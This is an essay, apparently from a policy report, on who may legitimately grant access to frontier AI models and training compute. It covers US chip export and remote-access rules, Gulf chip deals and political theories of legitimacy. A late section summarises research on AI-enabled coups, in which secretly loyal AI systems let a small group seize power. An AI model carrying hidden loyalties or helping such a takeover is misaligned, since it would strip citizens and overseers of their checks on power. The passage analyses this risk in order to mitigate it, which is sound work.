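With local inference, a government would run licensed or open-weight models on machines it controls, for official work and essential services. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. This prevents a foreign cloud company from disconnecting the service, but it helps little if the licence lets the supplier withdraw the model, or if the software needs regular authorisation from a server in California.

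**An open-weight fallback** A state that has stored open weights and can run them has a fallback that no foreign government can switch off. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, so a stored copy alone is not enough. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to regularly test switching to their fallback. Judging by the joint British and American results, a government that switched to Kimi K3 would keep a capable general model but lose a lot of ability on cyber tasks. If Washington restricted Chinese open models, American firms and allies might also find them harder to obtain.

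Several countries could share a supercomputer and the people to run it, as European states already do. This makes sense for small states, but someone has to decide who goes first when every member wants the machine in the same crisis. Imported chips also leave the group dependent on foreign suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, in which about 70% of the national AI projects tracked involve a foreign partner, usually an American one.

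For most allies, the best first purchase looks like enough local hardware to run an open-weight model as a fallback. A government can keep using that model without anyone's continuing consent while it negotiates for better ones.

### Washington's reply

American officials have defended their position only briefly in public. In June The National asked the State Department whether the new restrictions contradicted Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI. A representative replied that technological dominance and protecting critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". In September the senior official who spoke to Politico gave a more practical reason, saying the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

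This is a reasonable argument for a short head start. Every additional holder of a dangerous model is another place it could leak from, and American officials would answer to American voters for the damage. But allied hospitals and power companies often run the same software as American ones, so their defenders need time to fix it too. Allied testers may also find problems that the Americans missed. The argument supports a review with a deadline, but not an indefinite wait or a letter that treats a British security agency like a Russian one.

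A group of American senators also raised "serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect" in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski propose that supplier states keep access open for allied security agencies even when they close it to the public. Washington would keep most of its power to respond to a dangerous model, since it could vet a few dozen agencies beforehand.

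Woodward and Rogoyski also warn Washington that unreliable access will drive its allies to build alternatives. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own satellite system, Galileo. Europe has a similar motive to build its own frontier models, but the comparison is weaker on cost, because a navigation satellite works for more than a decade, whereas a frontier model needs an expensive successor almost every year. American officials may therefore doubt that Europe would build its own models, and as long as they do, threatening to build them will not win Europe much of a guarantee of access.

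## Who can grant the use of training compute

A European frontier model would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, most of them designed in the United States. Anyone who wants that much compute needs the agreement of several parties, most of which can stop the project but could not supply the compute alone.

### How compute differs from weights

A developer can give two evaluators copies of the same weights without leaving either with less, but chips have to be shared out. If a cloud company lends 1,000 chips to a university for the whole of March, nobody else can use them until April. Whoever authorises the use of compute is therefore also deciding who has to wait. They need a reason to put the university ahead of the next applicant, as well as evidence that it would do no harm.

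Compute is easier to withdraw than weights. Cloud companies usually charge by the chip-hour, meaning one chip running for one hour, so they already count how much each customer uses. They can set a limit beforehand and stop a job within seconds.

Cutting off a tenant doesn't undo a training run, because the tenant can download the weights the run produces. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a run in case a machine fails. If an operator stops a run at 90%, a tenant that has downloaded the latest checkpoint has a nearly finished model and can look for somewhere else to complete the training.

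An objection is therefore most useful before training starts, when nobody can test the model because it doesn't exist yet. The authorising party has to judge by the tenant's identity, its stated purpose and the size of the run. The size is fairly easy to estimate. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in training, and large runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, would take

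10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours.

A cloud operator that gets a request for 70 million chip-hours knows that the tenant wants to train a very large model, but not whether the model is for medicine or cyberattacks.

### The chain of permission for one rented cluster

Suppose a Malaysian investment fund buys 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips. A cloud operator in Johor runs them, and a software company in Singapore rents them all to train a fraud-detection model for a Thai bank.

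| Party | What it can grant | What it can only block |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker (Nvidia) | New chips and technical support | Uses that its sales contract forbids, mostly by refusing later orders |
| Exporting state (the US) | Nothing by itself; a licence lifts a legal obstacle | The shipment, and some later changes of use |
| Owner (the fund) | Use of the machines | Uses that its contract with the operator excludes |
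| Cloud operator | Logins and running time | Any job on the machines |
| Tenant (the software company) | Part of its own allocation, if its contract allows | Use of its allocation by others |
| Tenant's customer (the bank) | Nothing, as far as the chips are concerned | Use of its own data |

Nvidia's control is greatest before the sale. In November 2026 CNBC reported that the company would no longer sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Such a refusal is hard to get around while most large clusters use Nvidia's products, but its dominance may be weakening. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia now has 39% of the top AI developers' deals for future capacity, down from over 80% in 2023–2025.

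A company with an export licence can still choose not to ship. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. 24 Chasa's *САЩ са разрешили износа на близо 900 000 модерни чипа* takes these figures from a committee of the US House of Representatives. The number of chips that arrived is not known, and Nvidia has since stopped supplying the H200 to China despite holding some licences.

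Once the machines are running, the operator has most of the control in practice because it issues the logins. If the fund had a dispute with the operator, the fund might have to send somebody to the building. The bank is at the other end of the chain, and the operator may never have heard of it, even though the training run is for the bank's benefit.

Malaysia can also intervene by inspecting the building or cutting off its electricity. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

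None of these parties can give a permission that another has withheld. For example, the operator cannot waive a US licence requirement, and the Commerce Department cannot make the fund accept a tenant. Some researchers have proposed chips that would run only if several parties approved, but ordinary chips work for anyone who can log in.

### Chip licences and the Gulf agreements

A chip export licence normally covers a stated number of items for a stated recipient and use, and the Commerce Department can attach conditions. Until 2025 the United States blocked most large sales to the Gulf states because it feared the chips would reach China. It has since approved several, on terms that vary considerably between countries.

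| Country | Approved chips | Who may have them |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 35,000 in 2025; since July 2026, approved recipients need no licence | Government agencies, two Emirati companies and eight US companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 in 2025 | Humain, a state-owned AI company |
| Qatar | 300,000 in November 2026 | US-owned data centres (up to 200,000); QAI, a state-owned company (the rest) |

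The numbers for 2025 and for Qatar come from Wilkins's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips*. The Qatari split gives Washington a second form of control. Washington can't withhold a chip that has already arrived in Doha, but it can give orders to the American company that owns the building. It has less power over QAI, which mainly risks losing later shipments.

In October, Humain announced a further 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing capacity, including 50 megawatts for an American customer it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). More than half of this Saudi-owned compute would therefore serve an American tenant. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 84 megawatts would power about 40,000 chips.

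The UAE's terms are the most detailed. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the eight US companies as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not count as government agencies. The two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, have approval only until 6 April 2027. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or get individual approval from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which would consider security, their compliance record and US foreign policy.

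A shipment avoids the licence requirement only if the recipient and "all end users" are on the approved list, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). It is less clear whether a cloud company's tenants count as end users. If a Dubai bank that rents a few chips from Microsoft is one, Microsoft would need a licence to supply it. If only the company operating the hardware counts, the approved list controls who has the machines but does little to control who trains models on them. BIS traditionally treated cloud customers as receiving a service and not the chips, which favours the second reading, but its recent rule on rented chips favours the first.

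The UAE also promised to match its investment in chips with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) reports that Commerce justified the easier terms partly by the country's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran. A country that offered the US less might not get the same terms for an equally secure data centre.

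Commerce made the 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain conditional on security and reporting requirements, but published little about them. Its January 2026 rule on selling H200-class chips to China gives a better idea of what such conditions can contain. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* describes several:

- An independent laboratory in the United States confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.
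- The exporter lists any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, including foreign companies with a parent there.
- The exporter verifies the recipient's customer checks and physical security.
- The operator restricts remote access and the transfer of model weights.

An inspector can discover missing hardware fairly easily by counting chips and reading their serial numbers. The conditions on remote users are harder to check, because a cluster looks the same no matter who is logged in.

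### Renting chips that one may not buy

In October 2023 BIS barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" based in China or Macau. The rule did not expressly cover Chinese companies that rented time on someone else's chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then bought large numbers of chips, many of them to serve Chinese tenants.

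INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly got access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. According to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, the deal was worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. Renting gave INF Tech much of what buying the chips would have, since it could keep anything it trained. However, it could not resell the chips or move them to China, and the operator could disconnect it.

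The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS judges applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

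The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation a set of chips can do. This is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, so the Johor cluster would exceed the threshold if restricted companies used just under 40% of its capacity. BIS adds up the capacity at data centres that work together as one system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large job between two buildings. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take over ten years on 750 H100s. The threshold is far below the compute used for frontier training, but a company could use 750 H100s to fine-tune a large open-weight model or run one for many customers.

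The rule also covers chips already abroad. If the Johor operator replaced its tenant with a Chinese one next year, BIS would treat the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts systems that only rank or suggest products and content.

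Companies that want new chips in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient has an American parent and the supplier sends monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule formally abolished the Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on model weights. The United States therefore has detailed published rules on who may rent 750 chips abroad, but no longer has the Diffusion Rule's classification for the weights of the most capable closed models.

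BIS claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. It says that since 2023, chips have counted as "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity, and that exporters who broke this rule should report themselves. Nvidia's new limit on its customers matches that figure. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". That seems too mild, since for years a cloud company could have read BIS's own advice and concluded that renting out computing power was not an export.

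### The Remote Access Security Act and customer checks

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS license remote access to controlled items and punish violations, as it can for exports (Wise 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). Senators from both parties sponsored a Senate version, but the Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November. The bill lapses if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

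BIS had argued for the Act, which makes it awkward for the agency to now claim most of the same power without it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it is unclear whether the existing statute supports every part of the November rule.

The part about new shipments looks fairly sound legally, because export law has long let BIS block an item because of its intended use. BIS also has a reasonable argument about chips already abroad, since its regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user. A data centre could reply that its own use has not changed, since it still rents out computing power and the chips have not moved. The Act would settle most of this for future rentals, but not whether BIS was right about 2023.

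Both approaches depend on operators knowing who their tenants are. Under the November rule, an exporter must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether restricted persons own or control any of its tenants. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. For unlicensed sales, the exporter must also warn the buyer that switching to such a use later needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

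Checks on a company need to cover its parent company and owners as well as its address. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that in May 2026 BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate. Ownership records can also mislead. Arab News' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026) reports that the United States plans to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore chip firm whose controlling shareholder is an alleged spy for Beijing. If the allegation is true, checking only the firm's registered address would not have revealed it.

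Cloud companies inside the United States face looser rules. In January 2024 Commerce proposed that they verify foreign customers' identities and report foreigners who train large models that could be used for cyberattacks, but it does not appear to have made the proposal final. The November rule covers chips that leave the country, so a Chinese company seems free to rent 1,000 chips in Virginia, while a data centre in Johor needs a licence to serve it. American officials can watch and stop the Virginia operator more easily, but only if the operator knows who the customer is.

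### Who gets time on public computers

A university that can't afford commercial cloud prices can apply for public compute. In the US, one source is the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot under the National Science Foundation in January 2024. Researchers and teachers at American institutions submit proposals, and reviewers assess each project's merit, readiness and resource needs. Successful applicants get time on government-funded supercomputers or credit with commercial suppliers. Companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donated some of the capacity, so the foundation can award that part only while they provide it.

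The EU's EuroHPC programme buys supercomputers jointly with the countries that host them. It awards the EU's share of computing time through open calls and expert review, while national bodies award the rest under their own rules. It also has a route for companies that want to train AI models, with quick decisions on small requests and a fuller review of those above about 50,000 chip-hours. Britain's AI Research Resource includes the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Applicants can get small allocations after a fairly light review, but larger ones depend on competitive calls, some tied to government priorities.

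A grant of 50,000 chip-hours is enough to fine-tune an open-weight model many times, but only about 1/1,400 of what a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs. The table shows how long such a run would take on different numbers of chips, assuming each is as fast as an H100.

| Chips | Number | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | About 17 months |
| JUPITER, Germany, EuroHPC's largest machine | About 24,000 | About 4 months |
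| QAI's share of the Qatari approval | 100,000 | About 1 month |

Training at this scale is therefore physically possible on JUPITER, but every other user would lose access for four months. An allocation committee that has to serve climate scientists and drug researchers has little reason to agree. The largest commercial runs have already passed 10²⁶ operations. The EU wants to support "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, which would make runs of this size feasible, but private investors would pay for much of them and will presumably want a say in who gets computing time.

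Reviewers for public compute programmes mostly judge whether a project is good science and will run properly on the machine. That is reasonable for small allocations, which can't produce a frontier model. It would be inadequate for a gigafactory, because refusing the researchers' next application would not recall the model they had already trained. A programme that grants tens of millions of chip-hours should decide beforehand who will test the model and who may have its weights.

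### A tenant shares its allocation

Suppose the Johor operator notices that some jobs on the Singapore company's account come from engineers at another firm. The Singapore company passed the operator's checks and pays its bills, but nobody approved the other firm. How serious this is depends on who the other firm is and how many chips it uses.

If the tenant shared 200 chips with a Kenyan university, it has probably broken only its contract, and the operator can approve the university or end the sharing. If a Shanghai company is using 400 chips, the use is below the threshold in the November rule unless other restricted tenants push the total above it. The use may still break a condition of the licence under which the chips came to Malaysia. At 1,000 chips, the Shanghai company exceeds the threshold by itself, and neither the operator nor the tenant can make its use lawful without a licence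 from Commerce. That licence would not excuse earlier use.

The operator often won't know which of these cases it is dealing with. The engineers might be contractors working on the bank's model, in which case ending the tenancy could destroy months of legitimate work. A temporary stop is easier to justify:

1. The operator suspends the newcomer's logins and blocks downloads from the jobs it ran. If it can separate the bank's job, that job continues.
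2. It saves the logs and the latest checkpoint. Deleting them would destroy evidence and could ruin a lawful training run.
3. It gives the tenant a short deadline to explain who the newcomer is and who controls it.
4. It tells the fund and whoever holds the export licence, and takes legal advice on whether to report the matter to BIS.

The delay costs money because unused chip-hours can't be recovered. If all 2,000 chips stood idle for two days at $2.50 per chip-hour, the loss would be $240,000. The contract should settle who pays if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. The loss from a delay is limited, but the operator can't get a finished model back once the newcomer downloads it.

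An operator earns the same rent whoever uses its chips, so it may prefer not to find out who does. US export rules discourage this by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, and an operator that knows too little about its tenants may be unable to buy more chips. Even a careful operator can miss misuse, because the Singapore company might train a model with its own staff and then send the weights to Shanghai, and no unfamiliar login would appear on the account. Holland & Knight says BIS wants exporters to consider this possibility too, since the rule covers tenants that train models for restricted companies or provide models to them. The operator can't discover this from its logs, so it has to make the tenant name the companies it trains for, and refuse to renew the lease if the answers don't fit the amount of compute the tenant is using.

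## What makes an authorising party legitimate

The Johor operator can cut off a tenant because it runs the machines and its contract allows this. The US Commerce Department can refuse a chip licence because Congress gave it that power. Neither fact shows that the operator or the department has a moral right to decide who trains a powerful model. Political philosophers disagree about what gives one party the right to decide for others, and their theories give quite different answers about who may grant or refuse access to AI.

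### The right to decide

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, separates two judgements that people often confuse. An institution is justified if it is morally acceptable on balance and better than doing without it. It is legitimate if it has the right to rule particular people. On Simmons's account, a legitimate state has the right to be the only body that imposes binding duties on its subjects, to have them comply, and to use force against those who don't.

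Simmons compares states with businesses. An insurance company may be honest, cheap and good for the whole town, but it can't enrol a stranger and send her a bill. It must first have dealt with her in a way that gives it a claim, most obviously by getting her agreement. Simmons thinks the same is true of a state. Its good qualities give people a reason not to undermine it, but they don't give it a right to anyone's obedience. A state can therefore be legitimate towards some residents and not others.

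An export office or a developer claims much less authority than a state does, so it needs a weaker definition of legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) gives one for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. It defines an institution as legitimate if its officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and if other people have "content-independent" reasons to follow the rules or at least not to interfere. A content-independent reason does not depend on thinking the rule is good. For example, someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has a reason to wear a tie when the rules require it, even if they think that rule is a bad one.

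An authorising party is legitimate if it has the right to make the decision. The people bound by the decision then have a reason to respect it, even if they would have decided differently. A party may have the right to make one decision but not another. For example, the US Commerce Department might have the right to stop Anthropic from sending weights to Russia, but no right to stop a Canadian from using Fable to fix a spreadsheet.

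Legitimacy also depends on the kind of act. A developer that gives a bank access isn't telling anyone else what to do, so it hardly needs authority over third parties, though it may put them at risk without their agreement. A government that forbids or compels access is telling the developer what to do, so it needs authority over the developer.

### Legality and public acceptance

An official can act lawfully without having the right to decide, as a minister can in a military government whose courts enforce its decrees. Simmons treats lawfulness as one of a state's good qualities, along with stability and not persecuting anyone. Lawfulness helps justify the state, but does not by itself give it a right to rule.

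Legality still matters morally because it often shows whether someone with the right to decide has delegated it. If Congress has the right to make export rules, an official who exceeds them is using a power nobody gave him. The doubts about the legal basis for the June 2026 letter to Anthropic are therefore also doubts about its legitimacy.

Most social scientists follow Max Weber in treating legitimacy as public acceptance, so that a government is legitimate if its subjects believe it is. Simmons objects that this makes legitimacy a fact about the subjects when it should be a fact about the government. Weber's definition would also let a government become more legitimate by indoctrinating people, for example by using a very persuasive chatbot to raise its approval.

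People can also reject a government that has the right to hold office, because they are misinformed or because their side lost. Simmons accepts that social scientists have good reason to study such beliefs, since the beliefs help explain who complies. A developer that wants allied governments to respect its decisions will need them to believe it has the right to decide, but their belief doesn't give it that right.

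### Consent and the people who never gave it

Consent is the oldest of the main tests. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher whom Simmons follows, held that a government has authority over people only if they freely agreed to it, and only within the terms they agreed to. The agreement must be informed, and it cannot bind anyone to an immoral arrangement.

Consent explains the legitimacy of ordinary AI contracts well. A company that joins Project Glasswing knows the conditions and could have refused them. Consent explains the legitimacy of governments less well, because almost nobody has agreed to live under the government they have. Under a strict consent test, a careful judge and a secretive minister would both lack authority over most of the people they deal with, so the test could not help anyone choose between them.

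Immanuel Kant argued that nobody's rights are secure without a state, so people have a duty to join one whether or not they want to. Simmons replies that this doesn't explain why a person owes obedience to the particular state she lives in. *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism* takes the less demanding view that legitimate authority has several grounds, including distributive justice, and that other reasons can override obligations people took on voluntarily. This view seems more useful for AI because it allows a contract to carry considerable weight without making it the only possible source of authority.

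Consent can also be less voluntary than it looks. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak country can hardly refuse to join the WTO, because staying out would do it too much harm. A country that accepts American conditions because it has no other source of frontier models is in a similar position. Its agreement is some evidence that the terms are better than having no access, but not that they are fair.

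### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz starts from what an authority can do for the people under it. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, defends what he calls the service conception, which Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, breaks into three conditions:

- Normal justification: people act better on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority than if they don't.
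- Independence: on this matter, acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself.
- Dependence: the authority decides by weighing the reasons that already apply to those people.

Suppose a small hospital wants to let a new model look for flaws in its network. It can't test the model properly, but a national cyber agency can. If the agency tells hospitals to wait, the hospital will probably protect its patients better by waiting than by trusting its own judgement. Raz thinks the instruction should replace the hospital's own weighing of the arguments, not just be added to it. However, if the agency gave the instruction to help a domestic competitor of the model's developer, it would break the dependence condition, even if the hospital was safer as a result.

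In Raz's theory, consent can make an authority legitimate only if that authority would otherwise fall just short.

The usual objection is that knowing better doesn't give someone a right to give orders. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, rejects Raz's normal justification condition, both as a reason for a person to accept an authority and as a test of whether a state is legitimate. A financial adviser may manage her client's savings far better than he would, but she can't order him to hand them over. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, discuss Stephen Darwall's rival theory, in which authority depends on a relation between the person who gives an order and the person who receives it. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's condition is inadequate for political authorities in particular.

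Expertise alone does not seem to give a party the right to issue orders. Anthropic may know better than any hospital which hospitals can use Mythos safely, and hospitals would be foolish to ignore its advice. But it would need authority from a contract or a law to tell them what to do.

### Participation and results

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf draws two tests of legitimacy from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Decisions have "input" legitimacy when they express what the people want, usually through elections, and "output" legitimacy when they solve common problems and serve the common interest.

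Neither majority rule nor good results are enough alone to make an authorising party legitimate. A majority can vote to mistreat a minority, so Scharpf thinks majority rule needs a community whose members care to some extent about each other's welfare. Good results aren't enough because somebody has to decide what counts as good, and a capable dictator could claim excellent results and lock up anyone who disagreed. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) concludes that good performance on one test can't fully make up for failure on the other.

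Output legitimacy also involves a tension, because courts, bills of rights and independent agencies protect people from abuse, but each extra body with a veto makes it harder for a government to act. Similarly, if the developer, its government and the host country all had to approve every test of a model, fewer dangerous models would reach people who would misuse them, but useful tests would take longer.

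Scharpf's approach is harder to use as a moral test than it first appears, because he begins with the beliefs that lead people to comply. Simmons's objection to Weber therefore partly applies to him too. Avoiding it requires asking whether a government actually responds to its people and solves their problems, whatever they believe about it. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) argues that Scharpf's two criteria also leave out "throughput", which is how efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation the process is between the vote and the result. Most complaints about the White House's unpublished framework for AI models are about throughput.

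### Standards for bodies that nobody elects

Buchanan and Keohane wanted a test for international bodies that no world electorate controls. They reject the consent of states as sufficient, because many governments abuse their own people and have no right to consent for them. They do presume that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. They then add three standards:

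- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in serious injustice, especially violations of basic human rights.
- Comparative benefit: it provides something people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- Institutional integrity: its conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals.

An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these standards it meets and the more fully it meets them. It does not have to be perfectly just, because people disagree about justice, and if everyone supported only institutions they considered perfect, there would be none.

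Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these standards, so Buchanan and Keohane also want accountability. Accountability requires a standard for judging officials, information about what they did, and somebody able to penalise them. They note, however, that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. A developer could likewise answer carefully for its partner list to its investors and nobody else. Buchanan and Keohane therefore think outsiders should be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including whose interests count.

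The main weakness of this approach is that it gives no rule for trading one standard against another, so it doesn't settle whether a body that prevents many cyberattacks but regularly ignores its own procedures is legitimate. The standards may also be too lenient for AI, because Buchanan and Keohane wrote them for institutions that mostly lack coercive power, whereas the US government can imprison people. A government that demands a company's weights should probably have to meet these standards and also show that its own citizens authorised it.

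### A say for everyone affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Scharpf illustrates its appeal with Germany's central bank. When the bank set interest rates for Germany, it could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for the people who appointed it. The June letter similarly affected foreign users of Fable, who would have had no say even if American elections were flawless.

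A strict version of the principle, in which everyone affected by a decision may vote on it, would be unworkable. If criminals could use a leaked model to attack hospitals anywhere, a decision to share it affects almost everyone, and eight billion people would have a claim to vote on each partner. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that the principle is also circular, because who a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who gets to decide. Buchanan and Keohane add that the world lacks the free press, shared public debate and common institutions that a global democracy would need.

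If everyone has an equal say, the principle also gives a hospital that would lose its main security tool no more weight than somebody with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, though the hospital surely has a stronger claim. And if everyone with a say had a veto, one government could block a test that would protect everyone else.

A weaker version avoids most of these problems. People whom a decision could seriously harm should have someone to speak for them before it takes effect and get a reason afterwards. Their claim is stronger if the harm is severe or permanent. Before Commerce cut off foreign users, it could have called a few allied security agencies, even if it could not consult the public. Somebody would then have asked how the order would affect French hospitals, even though the French government would not have had a vote.

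### Governing through algorithms

Companies can also govern people without holding public office. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people who design a platform's algorithms govern its users by shaping how they deal with one another. He thinks such power is justified only if its holders use it for good purposes, exercise it properly, and are the right people to hold it. People governed by an algorithm can't judge the last two conditions unless somebody explains how it works.

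Frontier developers have this kind of power. Anthropic's new classifier changed what every Fable user could do, and users had no part in the talks that led to it. The developer can reply that unhappy customers are free to leave, which citizens usually are not. That reply is good while comparable models are available on different terms, but weaker if only two or three companies have a given ability or if a government imposes the same terms on all of them.

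### Exclusive access and the risk of a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe a more extreme danger. Their concern is with AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Seizing or keeping power takes many people. As *AI-enabled coups* puts it, even dictators rely on others, including soldiers and civil servants.
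2. Those people can refuse to help, which protects everyone else.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do much of their work and would not refuse if its controllers had made it loyal to them.
4. If a small group had the only such systems, it would no longer need those people's help, and nobody else would have comparable tools to resist it.

The group could therefore take over even an established democracy. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the research, names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. Its three risk factors are AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues consider concentration both between AI projects and within the leading ones, so several rival companies would not remove the danger if one executive controlled the strongest company's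 best model.

The argument depends on capabilities that may arrive unevenly. Models already do very well on simulated cyberattacks, but a group couldn't hold a capital city with cyberattacks alone, and a coup could still fail if too few soldiers joined it. The danger is therefore less immediate, but still worth planning for, because a group that already had the advantage would be well placed to block new safeguards.

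The concentration argument makes legitimacy depend on a decision's outcome as well, whereas the other tests mostly concern who decides and how. Davidson and colleagues give a reason to worry about even a perfectly proper decision if it leaves one group alone with a decisive capability. On Buchanan and Keohane's account of accountability, somebody has to be able to penalise officials who misuse their power, and nobody could penalise a group able to overpower the courts and the police. An elected government with every right to receive a model could therefore become unaccountable by being the only one to have it.

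Wider access reduces this risk, but every new recipient could leak the model or use it for crime. It would be sensible to give hosted access to several institutions that don't answer to the same person. A legislature's technical office, an outside evaluator and an allied safety institute could all check what the executive was doing with a model without holding a copy.

### Five decisions compared

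Three of the cases in the table are real kinds of decision: a developer's private partner list, the June letter, and a court order letting a litigant's experts inspect a developer's systems. The other two are hypothetical.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that, under the unpublished framework, the government could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election, refuse the Democratic National Committee, and keep both decisions secret. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, gives no evidence that this happened, but argues that outsiders could not tell if it did.

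Suppose a president takes office after a very close election. Her opponent has credible evidence of fraud, and the courts have not finished hearing it. She orders a developer to give her interior ministry sole access to its newest model.

In the table, "consent" means agreement by the people whom the decision binds or puts at risk.

| Case | Consent | Raz | Participation | Results | Buchanan and Keohane | All-affected |
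|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private partner list | Partners agree; the public does not | Good for partners, if security guides the choice | Fails | Good on the evidence so far | Useful, but hard to check | Fails |
| June 2026 letter | None from foreign users | Weak, since it stopped harmless uses | Partial, through an elected government | Weak after the first days | Weak: no published standard | Fails for foreign users |
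| Court's inspection order | The defendant may object | Good on evidence, weaker on security | Indirect, through legislation | Usually good | Strong: public rules, reasons and appeals | Good for the parties, weak for outsiders |
| Early access for one US party | None from the rival | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Order after a disputed election | Doubtful | Depends on the order | Depends on who won | Depends on the order | Weak until courts can review it | Fails if fraud cost voters their say |

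Giving one political party early access fails each of the tests. The developer and the favoured party might both agree to it, so it could pass a consent test that counted only them. But the rival party has no reason to accept it, and voters lose a fair contest. It also damages the elections that give the government its authority. An official can't justify it by claiming that the favoured party would govern better, because elections exist largely so that officials don't decide that themselves.

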